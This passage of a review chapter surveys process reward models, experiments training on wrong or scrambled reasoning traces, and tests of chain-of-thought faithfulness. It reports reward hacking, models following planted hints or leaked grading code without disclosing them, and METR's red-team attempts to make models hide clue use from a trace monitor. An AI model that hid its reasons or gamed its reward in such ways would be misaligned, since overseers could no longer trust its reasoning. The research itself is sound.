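An outcome reward gives the model no direct information about where a failed attempt went wrong. Process supervision provides that information by grading the steps of the reasoning. People can grade the steps in a limited number of solutions, and developers then train another model, called a process reward model, to predict those grades for new solutions.

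Under a common labelling rule, which *AutoPRM* (2024) traces to Uesato and colleagues, people look for the first serious error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the model revises it. They label the steps before it correct and the steps after it incorrect. If a trace for 29 + 57 starts with 9 + 7 = 15 and continues with 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, they label the second line incorrect too, although its arithmetic is right.

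In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used GSM8K to compare feedback on final answers (outcome feedback) with feedback on reasoning steps (process feedback). They measured the rate of wrong answers and the rate of trace errors, which are reasoning mistakes in solutions with right answers. Outcome feedback was enough for a low rate of wrong answers and needed fewer labels. A low rate of trace errors required process feedback or a learned reward that approximated it. Their best results were 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% trace errors, down from previous bests of 16.8% and 14.0%. They recommend outcome feedback where the result can be checked reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

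In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on the harder MATH problems, using about 800,000 human labels for individual steps (OpenAI, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, 2023). A model generated many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew.

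OpenAI also argued that process supervision is safer, because it trains a model to produce reasoning that people approve of, whereas an outcome reward may reinforce a bad process that happens to work. Safety methods often reduce performance, but here process supervision performed better. However, the test measured how well reward models choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model that writes the solutions also adapts to the reward model, and can learn to exploit its mistakes.

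### Why R1 did without it, and what has happened since

DeepSeek tried a process reward model while developing R1 but abandoned it. The model ranked finished responses well, but in large-scale reinforcement learning its benefit was small compared with the extra computation it required. It was hard to define a single step outside well-structured mathematics, and hard to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were often poor and human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. DeepSeek also thought that a model trained with a learned grader would inevitably engage in reward hacking, which means learning to score well without doing the task well.

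During one training run, DeepSeek saw the learned reward for helpfulness keep rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used preference-based rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM later reduced the cost of labelling by replacing human graders with sampling, according to *PRO-Step* (2026). The basic idea is to stop a solution after some step, let a model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. Because the score depends only on final answers, a flawed step can score well if the model usually recovers from it, so this approach shares some of the weakness of outcome rewards. Another method, GenPRM, trains the grader to write out its reasons before it gives a verdict.

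It may be possible to train graders without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for correctly judging whether a whole solution succeeded, and the models got better at finding the first wrong step. The improvement was smaller, 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points depending on the model, when the solutions were sequences of actions by an AI agent. There may be no wrong step to find when an agent fails because it left something out.

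The way step scores are combined also affects what a model learns to write. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% give a score of 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so this method favours short solutions. If a reward adds the probabilities, twenty steps score twice as much as ten, and a model can raise its reward by padding its trace with safe statements. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that feedback on steps can make training less stable and produce overlong reasoning unless the developer adds an overall constraint.

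Graders trained on mathematics don't transfer easily. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. In 2026, researchers are building graders for particular fields. *BioPRM* (2026) grades every step of a biological laboratory protocol and classifies errors by type. *PRO-Step* grades answers that draw on retrieved documents, so it has to check each step's logic and whether the documents support it.

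Reward hacking remains a danger. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a grader rewards steps that merely look plausible, a model "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". To address this, *VeriGate* (2026) keeps the answer check and adds step grades to it within GRPO, on the grounds that a trustworthy answer check is hard to exploit, while learned step grades can be biased. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned graders with a program that checks each step against formal rules. This check is harder to exploit, but it works only for steps that have a formal specification.

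### What each kind of training puts pressure on

| Training | What the signal depends on | Pressure on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only supervision | The answer | None, as there are no steps |
| Imitation of supplied traces | Every token of the trace and the answer | Direct, to match the source |
| STaR, TRICE and GRPO with an outcome reward | Whether the answer is right | Only through the answer |
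| Imitation of traces written with the answer in view | Every token of a justification | Direct, to resemble an argument for a known answer |
| Process reward | A grader's verdict on each step | Direct, to satisfy the grader |

In the two-trace case, pressure through the answer made the second trace more common because right answers followed it 90% of the time, against 20% for the first. If the model had ignored its traces and worked from the question alone, right answers would have followed both equally often, and on average their shares would have stayed at 90% and 10%. Training could still have raised accuracy by improving the direct calculation, without making either trace more accurate.

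On problems that the model can't solve directly, an outcome reward reinforces traces that help the model reach the correct answer, even if they mix languages or use a private code.

A process reward depends on the written steps, whether or not the model uses them to reach its answer. In the earlier addition example, the model that used its carries and the one that copied the answer key would get the same score for their steps and the same score for their answers. Combining the two rewards therefore favours correct steps and correct answers, but it doesn't favour the model that got its answer from the steps.

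## Training experiments with wrong, scrambled or missing reasoning

To find out what makes written steps useful, researchers keep the questions and correct answers in a training set but damage the steps. They may give a problem the steps written for another, scramble the words or replace the text with dots. They then train a fresh copy of the model on the damaged set and compare it with one copy trained on intact steps and another trained on answers alone. The answer-only copy matters because a model trained on useless steps can still score well if the problems are easy enough to solve without any steps.

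### A generator of checkable problems

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a small model can learn to reason or only memorises templates. It introduces iGSM, a program that generates school mathematics problems for this test. Each problem states some quantities in random order and asks for another. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every result is a whole number from 0 to 22.

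In an example from Puduppully and colleagues, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The training trace works out one quantity per sentence:

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
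| Ilea per manatee, w | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh, A | 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee, Q | A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee, m | Q + w = 39, which is 16 modulo 23 |
| Organs per salt marsh, z | A × m = 336, which is 14 modulo 23 |

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem never mentions the last two quantities, so the model has to infer them from the organs and animals that are mentioned. The generator records what each quantity depends on, so Puduppully and colleagues' checker can reject a trace that computes m as A + w instead of Q + w, even though A and Q are both 21.

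Ye and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 design. The models solved 99% of new problems like those in training and many that needed more operations than any they had seen. They almost never computed a quantity they didn't need. Before a model began writing its solution, researchers could use simple classifiers to identify the necessary quantities from its internal vectors. Deeper models solved longer problems than a shallower model of twice the size, although all of them wrote out their steps. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to reason and to plan the solution internally.

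### Right answers after invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training with models of 124 million parameters, then checked answers and traces separately. Every training trace was valid and contained only necessary steps, and no training problem needed more than 15 operations.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
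| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, 750 right answers followed an invalid trace. About half of those traces had a fault that a reader could find without seeing the problem, nearly always a line that broke the expected format. The other half looked sound on their own but didn't fit the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

The model often still reached the right answer because of the numbers involved. Of the 377 traces in which the main fault was a wrong input, 234 had a substituted input or a result that happened to equal the correct value. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Zeros are common in iGSM because one zero makes every later product in a chain of multiplications zero, and a model that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time. The 31.6% would probably be lower in a task where mistakes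 cancel less often.

Validity was still a strong sign of a right answer. On problems with 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. These models were also weaker than those in the original work. Ye and colleagues reported a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of such problems, compared with 39.7% for Puduppully and colleagues' main model. Training that model for twice as long made little difference.

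### Swapped and scrambled traces

Puduppully and colleagues then trained one model on problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. For others, they shuffled only the tokens at the start of each trace.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
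| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces learned to write irrelevant ones. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote a calculation about canned peas and canned broth in which every value was 0, then correctly answered 11. It scored 82% on familiar problems, compared with 88% for the model trained without traces, so the irrelevant traces didn't help. It presumably worked out its answers directly from the question. Its score was as high as 82% partly because nearly half of the familiar problems needed four operations or fewer, and it solved almost all of those. It solved only 30% of the problems with eleven operations, and beyond the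 training range it did little better than always answering 0.

Scrambling at the 10% setting barely reduced accuracy, even though it affected about 21% of all tokens because it always applied to whole sentences. At the 30% setting, accuracy on problems with 20 operations fell by almost half. None of the traces this model wrote passed the checker, but it still solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model trained without traces.

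One of its traces suggests how unreadable text can still be useful. In a problem about supermarkets, the first four quantities were 22, 22, 14 and 13. All these values appear in the jumbled opening, among fragments of words and punctuation, in a form that neither a person nor the checker could follow. The first readable line then correctly sets another quantity equal to 13. The example doesn't show whether the model read the 13 back from the jumble or calculated it again.

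### Do short solutions show planning?

Ye and colleagues took the fact that their model wrote no unnecessary steps as evidence that it planned its solutions. But its training traces had no unnecessary steps either, so Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, this model computed an average of 2.5 unneeded quantities per trace. Only 40% of its traces were as short as possible, compared with 99.9% for the original model. Whether a model writes short solutions therefore depends heavily on the solutions it learned from.

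The training questions also followed a pattern. They were always about the last quantity in a chain of dependencies, such as the organs per salt marsh, so a model that simply worked towards the end of the chain would appear to be selecting the steps it needed. Ye and colleagues had already tested their models on questions about other quantities, and Puduppully and colleagues did the same with theirs. When asked for the number of a manatee's salivary glands, for example, the model tended to go on and compute the organs as well, though it almost never computed the walruses.

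On problems generated with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions with unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. On problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the standard test can't distinguish planning from following the chain to its end. Yet more than 90% of the correct solutions to the changed questions had no extra steps, which would be hard to explain if the model ignored the question. These tests also don't settle what the classifiers found in the internal vectors.

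### Finding a path through a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from irrelevant traces. They trained models to write a path through a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls. The training traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance left. A program can replay a log and reject it if, for example, the search enters a wall or ends with a different path from the model's answer.

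The experiment used models with about 380 million parameters, each trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One training set contained mazes of corridors without loops, and the other contained mazes with walls placed at random. The table gives the share of correct paths on the kind of maze each model was trained on and on cave-like mazes, which were in neither set.

| Mazes and traces in training | Same kind of maze | Cave-like mazes |
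|---|---|---|
| Corridors, answers only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Corridors, intact traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Corridors, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, intact traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did at least as well as those trained on intact ones. Repeating the random-wall experiment from different starting weights gave a similar result. Accuracy dipped when only some of the training traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from a consistent pattern in the traces, even if the traces don't fit the problem.

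They also applied GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for DeepSeek-R1, which made the models more accurate but didn't reliably make their traces more valid. For the random-wall model trained on intact traces, accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The corridor model also became more accurate, and its traces stayed about 98% valid. The models trained on swapped traces improved too, without ever producing a valid trace.

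Puduppully and colleagues offer a reason why swapped traces failed on long iGSM problems but worked on unfamiliar mazes. Longer iGSM problems require more serial computation, whereas the unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size. The form of the answer may also matter, because an iGSM answer is one number while a maze path is a long list of moves, which gives the maze model many more forward passes after its trace ends.

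The benefit of irrelevant traces also largely disappeared in a model already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on corridor mazes, with the search log written as English sentences. On a related type of maze with longer corridors, the model found 99.3% of paths after training on intact traces, 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on answers alone. On cave-like mazes, training on answers alone did best, at 61.5%, and training on swapped traces did worst, at 38.1%.

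### Learning from traces that end in wrong answers

Other experiments used larger models and ordinary mathematics. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 traces from another model, QwQ. They also trained copies of the Qwen model on traces that ended in wrong answers or on traces they had altered. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

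| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Only traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, worked solution kept | 49.5% |

Training on wrong answers lowered the model's score by only 3.2 points. Most of that difference came from one test, AIME 2024, on which the model solved three fewer of the 30 problems. Removing every sentence with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think again" also had little effect. But training on steps in the wrong order gave no benefit.

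Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its individual steps. The results for altered digits support this less strongly than they may seem to. If 70% of digits are replaced with random ones, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. A model can learn from this that the right digit is the most likely one. It can't learn this when all the digits are random, and accuracy collapses.

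A trace with a wrong answer can also contain many correct steps. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) looked at ten wrong-answer traces from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that six had only minor problems. They also found that four of ten traces with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one, the model counted some combinations of school courses twice and still reached the correct total.

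Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on several kinds of reasoning trace and tested it on competition problems. Training on traces with right answers gave 23% accuracy, compared with 19% for traces with wrong answers and 17% for correct solutions written by people. The human solutions were harder for the model to predict, and having another model paraphrase them raised accuracy to 20%. The researchers argue that training text close to a model's own style can help more than text that is entirely correct.

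The model could tolerate only so much error in its training traces. The smaller model scored 12% before any fine-tuning and 8% after training only on traces that the larger Gemma model had deliberately written with invented formulas and false lemmas. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The same small model solved 36% of puzzles after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong ones.

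Training on a weaker model's reasoning can improve a stronger model even when that reasoning reaches wrong answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write reasoning traces for a 7-billion-parameter student. The student's average score on five tests rose from 30.7% to 43.8% when it trained only on traces with wrong answers, and to 50.8% when it trained only on traces with right ones. The two sets covered different questions, and the teacher probably failed on harder ones, so the seven-point gap doesn't measure the effect of correctness alone.

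In all three studies, the student model had already learned much mathematics or programming. Fine-tuning could teach it to write longer or better organised solutions, while the arithmetic came from its earlier training. A model trained from scratch on iGSM starts without this background.

### Dots and pauses

Some experiments train models on rows of dots in place of readable reasoning. The dots add parallel computation but no serial depth, so they should help mainly with problems that split into many independent parts.

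Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). One task was 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, so a model can check many combinations at once. In Puduppully and colleagues' summary, models trained with filler tokens did almost as well as models that wrote out checks that can run in parallel. Filler did not replace ordinary reasoning in which each step depends on the last. The models also didn't always learn to use the filler. In one run, a model with accuracy above 95% still scored 93% with only a tenth of the filler.

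Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained models with a special pause token, whose vector the model learns along with its other weights. The pauses helped when they were present in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the best number of pauses varied by task.

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that prompting a model to write dots didn't help, but some recent models do benefit from filler in the prompt. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots or a count to 50 raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a task that involved recalling a fact and then finding a letter in it. On a task that required adding two remembered numbers, counting raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help. The models must therefore have used the extra positions to work on the question, although the text there was unrelated to it.

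### Removing the text and keeping the computation

Nye and colleagues found that models lost the benefit of a scratchpad when further training made them answer directly. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) had more success by removing the written steps gradually. They first trained a model to write out its full working, then deleted a little more from the beginning of the working at each stage and continued training until only the answer was left. For 29 + 57, the target would shrink from the full written addition to its last few lines, and finally to 8 6.

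With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, reached up to 99% accuracy at multiplying two nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. Ordinary answer-only training failed beyond four digits. As with addition, the network could compute more with its fixed number of layers than answer-only training had taught it to, though the calculation still has to fit into the passes that write the answer.

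Coconut (Hao and colleagues, 2024) adds serial steps without adding text, as looped models do. It feeds the network's final vector back as the next input instead of using it to choose a token. An intermediate result can then return from the last layer to the first without being put into words. In training, these vectors replace the written steps one stage at a time.

On the school word problems in GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 34.1% with Coconut, compared with 16.5% when answering directly and 42.9% with written steps. Coconut did better than written steps, 97.0% to 77.5%, on a logic task that required searching through a network of statements. A successor, CODI (2025), trains a single model to reason both in text and in vectors, making its internal state just before the answer similar in both cases. Shen and colleagues reported that CODI matched written reasoning on GSM8K for a model of GPT-2's size.

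### The argument over calling traces "thoughts"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop describing the text before an answer as "thinking" or a "reasoning trace". They object to the assumption that readers can use this text to understand how a model reached its answer or to decide whether to trust that answer. They accept that the text improves accuracy, and they don't object to studying how it helps the model. Several of these researchers also worked on the maze and iGSM experiments.

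Their example is the word "aha", which DeepSeek's paper on R1 presented as a sign of sudden insight. A person may say it because something has just changed in their mind, but when a language model writes it, the only change is one more token in the model's input.

They also argue that longer text doesn't mean harder thinking. On familiar corridor mazes, the order of trace lengths closely matched the order of difficulty for A*, but this relationship disappeared on mazes with random walls. Given 100 grids with no maze at all, the same model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

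Their practical concern is misplaced trust. In an experiment they describe, people saw answers that they couldn't check themselves. Showing them the model's trace, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept the answer even when it was wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer itself. They suggest regarding the trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. In the notation used for training, a useful trace $z$ satisfies

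$$p(y^\star \mid x, z) > p(y^\star \mid x)$$

This condition doesn't require $z$ to make sense to a reader. The researchers therefore see no reason to restrict models to readable text if accuracy is the aim, and they mention reasoning in vectors as an alternative.

The evidence does not justify extending this argument to all written reasoning. The clearest evidence for it comes from small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, and Puduppully and colleagues say that applying their results directly to the most capable models would be unwarranted. Irrelevant or badly ordered traces lost their advantage in several harder or more realistic tests. Swapped traces failed on long iGSM problems and gave no clear benefit to Qwen3-8B, and Li, Cao and colleagues' model learned nothing useful from shuffled steps. These failures suggest that text does not help just because it is consistent.

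An invalid trace can also contain useful computation. The model trained on partly scrambled traces solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the one trained without traces. Its jumbled text contained correct intermediate results, though a reader would have learned very little from it. These experiments also measured only the validity of the traces, not their faithfulness.

In the swapping experiments, the training itself teaches the model to ignore its trace. The training loss rewards the model for writing a trace about a different problem, so the model has to learn to reach the answer without relying on that trace. This proves that a model can write a plausible trace unrelated to its answer. A model trained on relevant traces has no such need to ignore them. Researchers can test whether it ignores them anyway by changing its trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

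## Behavioural tests of whether the reasoning drives the answer

In a behavioural test, an experimenter changes the question or the trace and watches what the model writes next. The test requires no access to the network's internal vectors, so researchers can run it on almost any model.

### Two routes from question to answer

When a model answers after a trace, its input contains both the question $x$ and the trace $z$. Information can therefore reach the answer $y$ by two routes:

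$$x \to z \to y \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \to y$$

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call reasoning faithful if the information that matters for the answer passes through the trace. They set three criteria. A trace $z$ is sufficient if a reader can predict the answer $y$ from the trace alone, so that the entropy $H(y \mid z)$ is low. It is complete if the question $x$ then adds almost nothing further about the answer, so that $I(x; y \mid z) \approx 0$. It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

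Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint that names option A half the time and option B the other half, and the model always gives the hinted answer. The table shows four ways this could happen.

| What the model does | Uncertainty after reading the trace | Uncertainty the question then removes | Does changing the trace change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the same neutral trace either way, copies the hint | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
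| Argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint, copies the hint | 0 | 0 | No |
| Argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint, answers from the argument | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Writes that it will follow the hint, answers from the trace | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The model that argues for the hinted option and bases its answer on that argument meets all three criteria, yet a reader of the trace would never learn that the hint decided the outcome. The completeness formula measures only how uncertain the answer remains once the trace is known, not why the model argued for that option, which is what hint tests are designed to detect.

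### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the experimenter asks the model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the model mentions the hint in its trace.

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early version in 2023. In one test, they reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the right one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning.

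The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says this experiment rejects the simple diagram in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. That conclusion holds only if the traces are roughly the same with and without the bias. But these models wrote arguments for the wrong option, so the bias could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. The experiment is stronger evidence that the models failed to disclose the bias than that they bypassed their reasoning.

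In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. The hints included a professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, and grading code that revealed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39% (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

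Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer, making 41,832 runs in all. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged the hint better than its size did, though 12 models from nine families are too few to separate those influences.

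### What counts as acknowledging a hint

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of hints in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. The two tests used different prompts and model versions, and also different methods of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, isolated that last factor by classifying the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Sending the cases without a match to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found acknowledgements in 69.7%. The differences between methods were much larger for some hints.

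| Hint | Cases | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An earlier answer to stay consistent with | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Improperly obtained information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the phrase search and panel counted 883 acknowledgements that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet counted two that they did not. A model might write that the professor suggests B and that it will check, then argue for B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for the reason behind the answer may not, because the model presents the answer as the result of its own check.

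The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, went from ninth to third. Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct. A mention may be enough for a monitor who only needs to know that a hint was present, but the stricter standard is more relevant to someone who wants to know why the model chose B.

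Measures that don't rely on whether a model acknowledges a hint can also disagree with its acknowledgement rate. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Jia and colleagues then tested whether the trace was necessary by blocking each model's access to it during answering and measuring how much the probabilities of the answers changed. By this measure, Qwen3-8B depended less on its trace than the other model did.

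They took the acknowledgement rates as the standard and concluded that their necessity measure was unreliable. The result could also mean that Qwen3-8B mentions hints more often while depending less on its written reasoning. Acknowledging an influence and using the written reasoning are different behaviours, and comparing two models can't show which explanation is right.

### The trace and the visible answer

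Reasoning models usually follow the trace with a second text for the user, with the answer and often a short explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint and searched both texts for words related to that hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the visible answer | 32.4% |
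| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 visible answers. Models most often openly mentioned the influence of a professor's opinion, using such words in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases. With hints about an earlier answer, the words appeared only in the trace in 72.2% of cases.

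Part of this gap may come from the method. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which are more likely to appear by accident in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. This can't easily explain the figure for GPT-OSS-120B, since the share of cases with the words only in the trace also varied widely between models on the same questions, from 19.6% to 94.7%. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore miss many influences that someone reading the trace could find.

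### METR's objection

The hints in these experiments are easy to use. A model can read that the answer is A in one forward pass, so it can follow the hint without writing about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a model's failure to mention such hints is weak evidence about behaviour that takes several steps to work out, such as planning sabotage. METR tested this with harder hints, which it calls clues.

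METR first dealt with a problem in the Anthropic test it was replicating. The test used multiple-choice questions with clues to the right answer, and assumed that a model must have used the clue if it failed without it and succeeded with it. But when METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice without clues, the model got 16 of the 52 questions it had missed on the first run right on the second. Those switches happened by chance, so the model had no use of a clue to mention. Young's hints are less prone to this problem because they point to one particular wrong answer, which a model is less likely to switch to by chance.

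METR therefore used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model failed in all ten attempts without a clue. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue, a note about a software change, gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR had each model solve the clue alone and answer immediately. It counted a clue as needing reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

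The results depended on the definition of faithfulness. A strict definition required the model to acknowledge that it was using a clue, and models often failed to do this even when the clue was hard. A relaxed definition also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of working out the clue. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model that writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7, meets only the relaxed definition. In 21,272 runs with clues that needed reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed to meet it.

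METR also tested whether a reader who didn't know the clue could tell when a model had used it. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues so easy that models needed no reasoning to use them.

Professional testers then spent 119 hours writing prompts to make models hide what they were doing. One prompt told the model to write like a caveman who gets his answers from the trees and stars. The model adopted this style but still wrote out the arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when 56,892 is divided by 100. The testers' prompts made models less faithful on easy clues but not on hard ones. They also failed to evade the detector, partly because the traces looked odd.

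This is good evidence that models tend to write out calculations they can't do in one pass, at least when they haven't been trained to conceal them. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would work in practice. The model could solve the problems used in the runs without clues but not those used in the runs with clues, so the detector may have learned to recognise a correct answer given without a real solution. METR also had to instruct the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

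The detector's error rates would matter more if clue use were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every case it caught. METR expects that simple influences, such as an applicant's ethnicity affecting the assessment of a CV, may leave no sign in the trace. It tried to elicit concealment only by prompting, so it can't rule out that training would produce models that conceal better.

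Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a related objection to hint tests. They would call a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful if it omits the hint but correctly reports other parts of the computation. Other measures of faithfulness often disagreed with the hint test, and letting models write more raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90%. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

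### Contradictions without a hint

Some inconsistencies appear without any planted influence. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time, though at least one answer in each pair must be wrong. A single pair doesn't show what decided the answers, because it could result from a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" or from an ordinary mistake in one of them.

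Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces in which a model made an error and later continued as if it had not. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The model writes that the longest side is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have obtained 13 some other way. Experimenters can create this situation deliberately by putting an error into the trace.

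### Cutting the trace short or altering it

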